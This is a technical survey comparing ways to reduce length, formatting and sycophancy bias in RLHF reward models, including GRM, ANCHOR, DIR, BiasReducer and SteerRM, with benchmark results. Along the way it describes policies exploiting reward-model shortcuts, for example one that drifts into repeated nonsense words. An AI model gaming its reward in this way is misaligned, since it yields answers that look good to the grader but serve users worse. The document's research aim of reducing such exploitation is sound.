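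The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with PPO. The baselines' gold scores started to fall early in training while their proxy scores climbed, but GRM's gold score rose along with its proxy score. These runs had no KL penalty, which made them a harsher test than ordinary practice. When GPT-4o was used to compare the resulting policies on 100 prompts, the policy trained with GRM won 68% of cases and the ordinary reward model's policy won 27% for Gemma-based reward models. For Mistral-based ones, the figures were 73% and 21%.

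GRM also worked well in the experiment described at the start, in which 25% of the labels were flipped. Its gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly afterwards.

### Does GRM reduce dataset bias?

The flipped-label test covers random error but not systematic bias. The gold scores are similarly limited because the gold model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback. If that pool favours long answers, the gold model probably does too, and the experiment treats that preference as true quality.

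Regularisation may also do little against length and formatting bias. A language model has to keep track of length, lists and headings to write well, so features that are good for writing probably encode them clearly. Preserving those features leaves the information available to the reward head, and GRM's loss does not penalise the head for using it. Regularisation should work better against quirks that the base model has no existing feature for, such as an odd correlation that the network could learn only by distorting its features.

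The SFT loss may even reinforce a bias, because it trains the language head to write the chosen answers. If those are longer or more heavily formatted than the rejected ones, the language head learns that style as well. Computing the loss on other text may avoid this. Yang and colleagues tried ordinary pretraining text from websites, papers and books. With 400,000 preference pairs, this worked as well as using the chosen answers. With 40,000, the reward model scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, keeping half of GRM's gain over ordinary training, and 72.9% on MT-Bench, keeping almost all of it. A developer who distrusts the chosen answers could use pretraining text instead, with some loss of accuracy on small datasets.

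The available results are better evidence that regularisation improves general accuracy than that it reduces style bias. RewardBench's Chat-Hard category includes wrong answers that look attractive on the surface, and there the linear SFT version gained only 1.7 to 3.5 points over ordinary training. On one subset of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues measured 98.1% on Easy and 93.3% on Hard for an SFT-regularised GRM built on Llama 3, compared with 97.8% and 93.0% for FsfairX. GRM was slightly more accurate, but the gap between Easy and Hard was 4.8 points for both. Both models scored high on this subset, so it can't show whether regularisation reduces style bias in chat or code.

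An example from the PPO experiments also suggests that GRM may still favour heavy formatting. In a casual conversation, a user with a simple diamond-shaped kite asks how to get it in the air. The policy trained with GRM answered with four numbered sections under bold headings and a list of tips. This was still far better than the answer from one of the ensemble policies, which repeated nonsense words.

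### Consistency within an answer

An ordinary reward model is trained on one label for a whole answer, which gives little information about which part of the answer led to the label. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) spreads the label along the answer by adding a second regulariser to GRM.

They treat the reward of an unfinished answer as the average over the ways it could continue. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a language model gives the next token a probability of 0.95. Then

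reward before the token = 0.95 × reward after it + 0.05 × average reward of the alternatives

so adding the token can change the reward by at most 0.05. If its probability were 0.1, the reward could change by up to 0.9. Predictable tokens should therefore leave the score nearly unchanged, while surprising ones may change it a lot.

The method gives every prefix of an answer the same label as the full answer. It weights the loss on each prefix by the probability of the token that separates it from its neighbour, and by how strongly the neighbour's score agrees with the label. This brings the scores of neighbouring prefixes closer together, especially when the token between them is predictable. The probabilities come from a separate language model, which usually needs fine-tuning on the preference data first because most preference datasets contain answers from many generators.

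With Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs, the new method averaged 75.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.0% for the team's own GRM run. With 400,000 pairs, the averages were 75.7% and 73.2%. Most of the gain came from the neighbour's score. With 40,000 pairs, removing that score from the weight lowered the average to 73.5%, while removing the token probabilities lowered it only to 75.2%. When the reward models picked among several answers to mathematics problems, the new method raised the average success rate from 46.7% to 48.6% for Llama 3's answers and from 12.6% to 13.3% for Mistral's.

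Zhou and colleagues also used each reward model to choose training pairs for a policy, and the new method's policy consistently wrote shorter answers than GRM's. The quality scores were almost identical (0.678 and 0.676). The answers may be shorter because the new method gives the first few words of a chosen answer the same label as the full answer, which weakens the link between length and reward. This result is the most direct sign of reduced style bias among these regularisation experiments, but it rests on small models and a single set of prompts.

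*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) proposes a simpler penalty that doesn't need a second language model. The penalty sums the squared differences between each intermediate token's score and the final score, and treats the final score as fixed. It is smallest when each intermediate score equals the average final score of answers that begin the same way. A second penalty keeps the scores smooth from one token to the next.

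### Anchoring features when the dataset changes

GRM preserves the features indirectly, by keeping them useful for writing. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, instead penalise any movement of the features themselves. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the base model during training and adds

λ × average squared difference between the reward model's features and the frozen copy's

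to the preference loss. The average covers the final layer's features for every token in both answers, so the penalty doesn't teach the model to imitate the chosen one.

Le and colleagues tested this on weak-to-strong learning, in which a small model labels the pairs that train a larger one. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama teacher on half of a source dataset with its real labels, had it label the other half, and trained an eight-billion-parameter student on those labels. The table shows the student's accuracy on the source dataset and two others. The last column shows the accuracy of a model of the same size trained on the source dataset's real labels.

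| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary student | With ANCHOR | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF, helpful half | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 68.7% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 76.7% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 70.3% | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF, helpful half | 62.7% | 66.6% | 64.7% |
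| HH-RLHF, helpful half | HH-RLHF, helpful half | 72.6% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful half | HelpSteer3 | 68.9% | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful half | UltraFeedback | 70.5% | 71.1% | 71.5% |

Le and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on weak labels pulls the features towards the source dataset. ANCHOR generally reduced that movement. The team froze each trained model's features and fitted a new linear head with real HelpSteer3 labels. The head on ANCHOR's features was more accurate than the head on the ordinary student's, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.9 points on HH-RLHF. The strongest penalty kept the features closest to the base model but gave worse accuracy. The smallest of the three λ values they tried worked best, so a smaller one might work better still.

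Simpler restraints also helped, though less consistently. With HelpSteer3 as the source, early stopping raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by 2.3 points over the ordinary student, a penalty on changes to the model's parameters raised it by 2.7, and ANCHOR raised it by 6.7. On UltraFeedback, however, the parameter penalty beat ANCHOR by about a point. ANCHOR added 14% to training time in one typical run. The comparison did not include GRM, so it doesn't show whether a text loss or a direct penalty preserves features better.

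ANCHOR closes only a small part of the gap that appears when a reward model is trained on one dataset and tested on another. Averaged over all the transfers, the ordinary student scored 6.37 points below a model trained on the target dataset's own labels, and the ANCHOR student scored 5.45 points below it. Models trained on the source dataset's real labels still scored 5.22 points below it. ANCHOR therefore removed most of the loss due to weak labels but none of the larger loss due to the change of dataset, where differences in bias and in legitimate preferences would appear. In one case, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than its teacher on HH-RLHF at every strength of the penalty.

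These transfers also don't test for length bias. The chosen answer was the longer one in 56 to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34 to 43% in the three harmlessness datasets that Le and colleagues also used. They tested each reward model only within its own category, so a length preference learned from the source dataset would usually have helped on the other datasets in that category too. Training on helpfulness pairs and testing on harmlessness pairs would expose this preference, but the results would also reflect real differences in what the annotators wanted.

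### Preferences inherited from the base model

Keeping the base model's features may also keep its preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* gives the clearest evidence. It used ten leading reward models to score one-word answers to 54 variations of questions about the best or worst thing ever. For reward models built on Gemma, the ten highest-scoring words included an average of five about communion, such as "love", and none about agency, such as "freedom". For those built on Llama, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference before any preference training.

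Training on about 100,000 pairs with the ordinary loss narrowed this gap substantially. But a large gap remained between two GRM reward models, one built on each family, after more than 630,000 pairs.

Feature preservation would predict this, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the GRM models were trained on a different mixture of data and then went through a stage of ordinary training on Skywork pairs. The paper calls for more targeted experiments. A fair test would be to train an ordinary reward model and a GRM from each base model on identical pairs and compare the gaps.

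The same concern applies to style. Many reward models start from instruction-tuned chat models, which have already learned to write long, formatted answers, and a regulariser that keeps them close to that starting point could preserve a bias towards such answers. Before using GRM or ANCHOR, a developer should therefore train reward models from two or more base models on the same data and compare their scores on the same counterfactual pairs. If the skews differ, some of the bias comes from the base model, and stronger regularisation may make it harder to remove.

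## Penalising shortcuts in training or removing them afterwards

A text-generation loss preserves the base model's features, so the reward head can still use length and formatting. Developers can also target a shortcut in the model itself, either by adding a term to the training loss that discourages it or by editing the reward model after training.

### Hiding a shortcut from the reward head

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, measure a reward model's dependence on a shortcut by mutual information. This is zero when two quantities are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other, even if the relationship isn't linear. Their method, DIR, tries to maximise

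I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; b)

where b labels the shortcut in each pair. For length, b records whether the chosen answer is longer.

Maximising the first term leads back to the Bradley-Terry loss. The second term is too hard to compute directly, so DIR trains a small classifier q to predict b from h, the difference between the two answers' features. It then adds this penalty to the reward model's loss:

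λ × average over pairs i of [ log q(bᵢ | hᵢ) − average over pairs j of log q(bⱼ | hᵢ) ]

Suppose a batch has two pairs, one won by the longer answer and one by the shorter, and the classifier gives the correct label a 90% probability in both. The bracket is log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1) = 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, the bracket is zero. Each training step first improves the classifier and then changes the reward model's features to make the labels harder for the classifier to predict. The reward head's only input is these features, so it can't use information that they no longer contain.

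Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the Skywork pairs. With λ = 1, the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. A stronger penalty had a much larger effect:

| Penalty | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| λ = 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

The stronger penalty also lowered RewardBench accuracy, so Li and colleagues recommend λ = 1. They used the λ = 1 reward model to train a Llama policy with PPO. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions, the new policy beat the starting one in 54% of comparisons, and its answers averaged 679 tokens, down from 754. Its average score on nine other benchmarks rose by 3.4 points, but 2.6 of those came from one trivia test.

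DIR can penalise several shortcuts at once, with a classifier for each. The team planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in a training set, mostly in chosen answers. Penalising length alone raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard from 39.9% to 44.3%, and penalising both length and the phrase raised it to 46.9%.

Reducing the mutual information to zero would be a mistake if length is partly a sign of quality. In the earlier example, the longer answer won 70% of the labels but only 58% of careful judgments, so length shares 0.082 nats of information with the labels and 0.013 with the careful judgments. The ideal reward model would keep those 0.013 nats, but the loss doesn't specify how much to keep.

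### Rewarding dependence on the prompt

A reward model that ignores the prompt can judge an answer only by features such as its length and tone. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, describe reward models' attention to the context as insufficient and distracted. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, attribute this partly to training pairs in which an answer's quality hardly depends on the prompt. Such pairs encourage the model to ignore the prompt.

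Mao and colleagues dealt with this problem by choosing which pairs to train on. DARM changes the loss instead, which in outline becomes

preference loss − λ · I(prompt; score | answer)

The added term is the conditional mutual information between the prompt and the score, given the answer. If an answer gets the same score under every prompt, the term is zero. The DARM team reports more accurate and consistent scores than strong baselines on familiar and unfamiliar data, and better policies after reinforcement learning.

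The method doesn't require a developer to name a shortcut, but a reward model can depend more on the prompt without judging answers any better. For example, a model could increase this term by adding five points to every answer to one prompt, without changing how those answers compare with each other. Biases that vary with the prompt would also increase the term.

### Curbing extreme scores

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes over-optimisation mainly to the size of the feature vectors. Bradley-Terry training makes some of these vectors much larger than others. The score is the product of the reward head and the features, so an answer with very large features can get an extreme score.

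Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, pushes the scores in each training batch to add up to zero. The simplest penalty of this kind is

λ × (sum of all scores in the batch)²

Scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 sum to zero, so they incur no penalty. Changing the 2 to a 9 would raise the sum to 7 and the penalty to 49λ. Scores of 9 and −9 would cancel, so the penalty discourages lone outliers but doesn't strictly limit the size of scores.

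Hong and colleagues tested reward models on familiar and new prompts, with answers from familiar and new language models. Their method did better than the baselines in all four combinations and improved accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5% over ordinary training. In reinforcement learning with eight-billion-parameter reward models, it shortened the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 40% and raised the win rate by 7%. The penalty does not refer to length, so long answers may have been getting many of the extreme scores.

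### Adding quality ratings

A single preference label doesn't show whether an answer won because it was correct or because it was long. Some datasets also rate each answer on several qualities, as HelpSteer does for correctness and verbosity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one model on both kinds of data:

total loss = preference loss + regression loss on the ratings

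One output predicts the preference and others predict the ratings, all from the same features. If two long answers have different correctness ratings, the features have to distinguish them, and the preference output can then use that distinction.

The team found that the ratings made the preference score harder to exploit on unfamiliar data, where leading methods struggled. The preference pairs also improved the rating outputs. A 7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. The method needs no list of shortcuts, but good ratings are scarce. Ratings can also be biased, for example if annotators give long answers higher marks for correctness.

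### Removing a direction from a finished model

Retraining is expensive, and many developers use reward models that someone else trained. Fein and colleagues correct a finished model in two steps. They first collect the final-layer features of answers with a shortcut and answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove the part of each answer's features that lies along p:

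h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component. If the reward head is a linear function w, replacing it with w − α (w · p) p gives the same scores without changing the features, so the correction adds almost no computation to scoring.

The result depends on how well p isolates the shortcut. Suppose the features have two coordinates, one for content quality and one for length, and the head weights them by 1 and 0.5. A direction that captures only length is (0, 1). If the long answers used to find p were also more thorough, p might be (0.6, 0.8) instead.

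| Answer | Features | Original score | Clean direction removed | Mixed direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and decent | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Long and padded | (1, 4) | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Long and thorough | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The original model wrongly ranks the padded answer above the short one. Removing the clean direction fixes this. Removing the mixed direction changes the head to (0.4, −0.3), which cuts the weight on quality by 60% and penalises length, so the thorough answer now ranks below the short one.

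Fein and colleagues compared concise and verbose correct answers to the same mathematics questions to keep quality out of the length direction. Their correction worked on models with opposite length biases. On RewardBench 2, it cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers, and raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for a newer Skywork model, which penalised them too heavily. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call this no worse than the original, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points.

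They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. With directions fitted on other AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models. On mathematics questions, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Another of their experiments shows that a correction can remove useful information. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and noted which version a reward model scored highest. They correlated that preference with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. For one Skywork model built on Qwen, removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For one built on Llama, the same correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, although applying it at half strength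 did not lower it. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for both. A developer therefore needs some answers whose correctness is known to set the correction strength for each model.

### Which biases yield to a linear correction

Fein and colleagues call a bias low-complexity if removing a few directions corrects it, and high-complexity if not. Low-complexity biases include length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. High-complexity biases include sycophancy and preferences for a particular language model's style.

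The sycophancy test added a suggested answer to each user's question and used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models still favoured it in 24 to 63% of cases. A linear correction couldn't reduce this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. In these models' features, agreement with the user overlaps with useful evidence about the answer.

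Preferences for a language model's style have many sources and vary with the prompt. The correlation between reward and resemblance to a given language model's writing averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

DIR's results on sycophancy look more encouraging. When Li and colleagues added their planted phrase to rejected answers, an ordinary reward model was 82.6% accurate and DIR's was 88.6% accurate. But a fixed phrase is a surface feature, like bold text, while telling good agreement from bad requires judging whether the user is right. The division into low- and high-complexity biases is also based on tests of one kind of correction on five models, so a nonlinear method might still remove some high-complexity biases.

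### Choosing corrections for a new dataset

A developer may not know which shortcut matters on a new set of prompts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, prepare several corrections in advance and choose among them without new preference labels:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the Skywork pairs, with one coordinate assigned to each attribute on a list that includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. Rewritten answers show the autoencoder which way each coordinate should move.
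2. For each attribute, compute the covariance C between the reward model's features and the attribute's coordinate. This is the direction to remove.
3. Choose the strength λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs within a fixed budget.
4. On the new dataset, rank the attributes by how strongly they vary with the reward and by how much their corrections would change the scores. Apply the correction with the best combined rank, or several of the best.

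The new reward head is

w′ = w − λ (w · C) / (C · C) × C

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the same edit as Fein and colleagues' when the head is linear, with a different way of finding the direction. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. Arena-StyleConflict consists of Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and RRM is a retraining method that adds constructed pairs.

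| Method | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| RRM retraining | 56.7% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, one correction | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, several corrections | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

RM-Bench Hard and Arena-StyleConflict both favour a model that penalises style too heavily, so the gains on JudgeBiasBench are more informative. For example, removing each direction at full strength gained more than tuning the strength on RM-Bench Hard (7.7 points against 6.2) but less on JudgeBiasBench (4.1 against 6.0).

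Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with a Mistral reward model, using versions from before and after several corrections. Correcting the reward model shortened Qwen3-4B's average answer from 331 to 285 words and raised its quality from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5. It shortened a three-billion-parameter Llama policy's answers from 318 to 291 words, with no real change in quality.

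The method needs few examples to choose a correction. With 100 examples from each part of a dataset, it made the same choice as with the full data in 89% of trials. But an attribute can vary strongly with the reward because it goes with better answers. On a dataset where longer answers are better because they are more thorough, this ranking could select the length correction and remove useful signal.

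### Editing earlier layers

A reward model processes an answer through many layers before it reaches the reward head. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, suppress formatting in the early ones. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and strip the formatting from a copy of each. They then used a public sparse autoencoder to split the reward model's activations into features, and scored each feature by

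average increase under Markdown / (variance of the increase + a small constant)

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high score means that formatting activates the feature strongly and consistently. SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero and reconstructs the activations from the rest. Most of the top 100 candidates came from layers 1 to 3, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold text.

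Across six Llama-based reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench Hard but fell by 5.1 points on Easy and about one point on Normal. No model gained more than 10.3 points on Hard, so the 13.2-point gain mentioned earlier alongside patterning's result is not typical.

The features don't transfer safely between models. When Sun and colleagues applied features found in a Skywork model to Tulu, another reward model of the same size, Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal from 73.8% to 63.4%. Style gives no clue on Normal, so the drop there means the edit damaged the model's judgment of content. Normal barely changed when the features came from Tulu itself.

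Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that effective correction requires a sparse autoencoder. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't, since their method also starts from a difference of averages. The important difference may be that their projection removes only as much of the direction as an answer contains, while Sun and colleagues subtracted the same vector from every answer, including plain ones that had no formatting to remove.

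Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons whose activity correlates with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They fix each of these neurons at its median value, so that it can't contribute to a difference in score between two answers. The edit covers less than 2% of neurons. They used 500 labelled RewardBench pairs to find the neurons and choose how many to fix.

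The table compares their method on the reward model FsfairX with two simpler corrections. One subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the other estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it. The last two columns give AlpacaEval 2 results for a Llama policy trained on each version's preferences.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
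| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 39.5% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 47.1% | 43.1% |

Shinoda and colleagues' method hardly changed the RM-Bench scores on this model, although they emphasise that it avoids the trade-offs of the other two. It did better on a smaller Gemma-based model, where Hard rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and Easy fell by half a point. The simple length penalty gave the best length-controlled win rate and improved accuracy on Normal, so any more complicated correction for length should have to beat it. The regression correction went too far, and the resulting model did far better on Hard than on Easy.

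### What a developer has to know in advance

Most of these methods can only correct a shortcut that someone has already named.

| Method | Shortcut to name | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| DIR | Yes | A shortcut label for each training pair |
| DARM | No | None |
| Sum-to-zero regularisation | No | None |
| Preferences plus ratings | No | Answers rated on separate qualities |
| Fein and colleagues' projection | Yes | Answers with and without the shortcut |
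| SteerRM | Yes | About 500 matched answers and a sparse autoencoder for the base model |
| Neuron edit | Yes | About 500 labelled preference pairs |
| BiasReducer | A list of candidates | Labelled source pairs, rewritten answers and unlabelled answers from the new dataset |

A program can easily label length or bold text. Sycophancy is harder to label because someone has to decide when agreement is justified. DARM and sum-to-zero regularisation don't need these labels, but they don't let the developer choose which preference to weaken or by how much.

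## Comparing the remedies and choosing one

Most papers on reward-model bias compare a new remedy with ordinary training or with similar remedies. Only a few test different kinds of remedy on the same reward models, and they leave out obvious candidates.

### Regularisers on the same data

Zhou and colleagues compared several training methods using the same 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They copied the figures in the first five rows below from Yang and colleagues and retrained GRM themselves. The columns are the four RewardBench categories.

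| Method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 37.3% | 59.9% | 64.8% |
| Margin | 97.2% | 37.5% | 56.8% | 72.7% |
| Label smoothing | 91.6% | 39.0% | 53.8% | 60.2% |
| Ensemble | 96.1% | 38.2% | 58.8% | 67.6% |
| GRM, original run | 94.7% | 40.8% | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| GRM, retrained | 96.6% | 41.0% | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| GRM with consistency within answers | 95.0% | 48.2% | 84.2% | 75.8% |

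On Chat-Hard, the category with superficially attractive wrong answers, every method scored below the 50% that guessing would give. GRM's advantage over ordinary training comes almost entirely from safety and reasoning. The two GRM runs differ by 15.4 points on safety, more than most gaps between methods.

The base model and the data mattered more than the choice of regulariser. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on a mix that included Skywork pairs scored 74.1% on Chat-Hard with GRM and 75.9% with the consistency method.

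The paper has a similar table for 400,000 pairs, in which ordinary training beats GRM on Chat-Hard by 50.7% to 40.1%. That result is probably a copying error, because the baseline averages in the table match those Yang and colleagues reported for a different model, Mistral 7B, trained on 40,000 pairs.

### Retraining against editing

Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer, which edits the reward head, with two ways of fine-tuning the same five finished reward models. One adapted RRM, and the other used counterfactual pairs for the attributes that BiasReducer corrects. The table shows accuracy on JudgeBiasBench, with several BiasReducer corrections applied together.

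| Reward model | Original | RRM | Counterfactual pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 73.9% | 77.3% | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| GRM, Llama 3B | 70.1% | 76.4% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 63.2% | 63.5% | 68.7% | 76.6% |
| InternLM2 7B | 57.8% | 62.3% | 61.9% | 63.7% |
| GRM, Llama 8B | 70.1% | 78.4% | 73.7% | 74.7% |

BiasReducer has the best average, but its lead over RRM comes from one model. Without RM-Mistral-7B, RRM averages 73.6% and BiasReducer 73.2%.

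BiasReducer also had an advantage in this test because it selected corrections separately for each of JudgeBiasBench's seven subsets, each built around one bias. It used the test answers to select them, though not their labels. A developer's prompts aren't sorted by bias, and when the team instead applied one correction everywhere, selected on Skywork pairs, the average gain on JudgeBiasBench was only 1.0 point, compared with 6.0 points with one correction per subset.

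On RM-Bench Hard, where BiasReducer made a single choice for the whole benchmark, it beat RRM on all five models, by 1.6 to 7.9 points. Its lead was largest on chat (44.8% against 33.3%) and small on mathematics (48.0% against 46.1%). The comparison uses only the Hard split, so it doesn't show how much accuracy either method lost on Easy.

These results also show that remedies can be combined. The Qwen3 model had already been trained on data from Skywork's large-scale curation, and BiasReducer still raised its Hard score by 7.0 points. The eight-billion-parameter GRM gained 13.0 points.

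### Patterning and SteerRM

Patterning reweights the training pairs and retrains the model, while SteerRM suppresses formatting features in a model that is already trained. Wang and colleagues compare Patterning's 14.2-point gain on RM-Bench Hard with SteerRM's gains of 10.3 points in its main configuration and 13.2 points when Sun and colleagues used RM-Bench answers to find the features. The last row shows a third SteerRM result, which uses features taken from another reward model.

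| Method | Base model | Hard before | Change on Hard | Change on Easy | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three-loss target | Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | +14.2 | −14.0 | 50% |
| Patterning, fifteen-loss target | Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | +10.2 | −5.6 | 65% |
| SteerRM on Tulu, main configuration | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | +10.3 | −5.5 | 65% |
| SteerRM on Skywork, RM-Bench features | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | +13.2 | −6.9 | 66% |
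| SteerRM on URM, borrowed features | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | +14.2 | −11.2 | 56% |

The break-even share puts the gain on Hard and the loss on Easy on one scale. Let s be the share of pairs in which the better answer also has the richer style, among pairs whose answers differ in style. The correction then changes accuracy on those pairs by

s × (change on Easy) + (1 − s) × (change on Hard)

and breaks even at

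s = gain on Hard / (gain on Hard + loss on Easy)

If style agrees with quality in 58% of these pairs, the three-loss weights lower accuracy by 2.2 points, while the fifteen-loss weights raise it by 1.0 and SteerRM's main configuration raises it by 1.1. By this measure, the fifteen-loss weights and SteerRM are about equally good, and the three-loss weights are the worst option even though they gain the most on Hard.

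This calculation assumes that the reward model will score ordinary pairs. Training pushes a policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, so style and quality can conflict more often than they did in the data. A developer who plans heavy optimisation can therefore reasonably accept a somewhat larger loss on Easy.

The table can't be used to rank the two methods because they started from different base models, and the order changes with the base model. On Gemma 2 2B, patterning gained 16.0 points on Hard and SteerRM gained 5.7. On Llama 3.1 8B, patterning gained 2.8 and SteerRM gained 9.2. Patterning reused weights computed on Gemma 2 9B in both cases, which probably explains much of its weak result on Llama. SteerRM used a sparse autoencoder made for each base model. The reward models also differed in training data and in how strongly they initially favoured style.

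SteerRM's results also vary with its settings. On one Skywork model, the gain on Hard was 1.4 points with 100 pairs of formatted and plain answers, 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000. A difference of three or four points between methods could easily come from a setting like the number of pairs.

Curated data gives a useful benchmark for both methods. The smallest curated Skywork model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, relies more on style than the patterned nine-billion-parameter model (a gap of 35.5 points between Easy and Hard, compared with 17.0). But it judges content much better, scoring 78.0% on Normal compared with 69.1%. A developer who can use a well-curated public model may gain more from doing so than from correcting a reward model trained on weaker data.

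### GRM against reweighting

None of these papers compares language-preserving regularisation with reweighting on one mixture with a known bias. Neither Yang and colleagues, who introduced GRM, nor Zhou and colleagues included reweighting. Wang and colleagues did not include GRM in their patterning experiments. Liu and colleagues edited two GRM models but didn't reweight any training data.

The closest available evidence comes from two separate papers that used the same base model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

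| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap between Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on Skywork pairs | 85.8% | 67.2% | 41.5% | 44.3 |
| Patterning, three-loss weights | 68.1% | 65.9% | 57.6% | 10.5 |
| Patterning, fifteen-loss weights | 76.5% | 65.2% | 49.9% | 26.6 |
| Released GRM | 87.6% | 68.2% | 39.1% | 48.5 |
| Released GRM with SteerRM | 83.3% | 68.1% | 44.8% | 38.5 |

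The GRM has about the same style bias as the ordinary reward model, which supports the earlier argument that preserving language features doesn't stop a reward head from using style. Reweighting to target style narrowed the gap considerably. But the GRM is a separate release with its own training data and settings, and patterning used RM-Bench losses to choose its weights. The table therefore can't show how the GRM would have performed with the Skywork pairs, or whether reweighting would beat it on a new benchmark.

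A fair experiment would add a length bias of known strength to one of several data sources and train every reward model from the same base model. It would compare ordinary training, GRM, source weights, pair weights, and GRM combined with pair weights, with several runs of each. It would test them on pairs in which length and quality conflict, pairs of equal length, and preferences from a source left out of training. Existing results suggest that GRM would do best on the left-out source when data is scarce, and that targeted pair weights would do best when length and quality conflict. Combining GRM with pair weights may be the most useful, since they change different parts of training.

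### What each remedy needs and costs

The table lists what a developer needs before using each remedy. "Trusted pairs" means pairs with reliable labels that guide the correction. Every remedy also needs reliably labeled pairs for the final evaluation. The accuracy losses come from different models and tests, so a developer can use them to see what to watch for but not to rank the methods.

| Remedy | Source tags | Named bias | Trusted pairs | Extra training | Accuracy lost |
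|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-checked curation | No | No | Yes | Several rounds of training and labelling | None on Easy, but some models came to penalise long answers |
| Counterfactual pairs | No | Yes | To decide when to stop | Short fine-tuning | About 0.9% on RewardBench for three features |
| MORE | Yes | No | No | None | Almost none on average |
| AutoMixAlign | Yes | No | No | About one extra run | Not measured for style |
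| Patterning | No | No | Yes, split by style | About 2,000 B200 hours and a new run | 14.0 points on Easy, or 5.6 with the finer target |
| GRM | No | No | To tune the text loss | None | None measured, but the style gap remains |
| DIR | No | Yes | To set the penalty | A small classifier | 14.0 points on Easy when λ rises from 1 to 10 |
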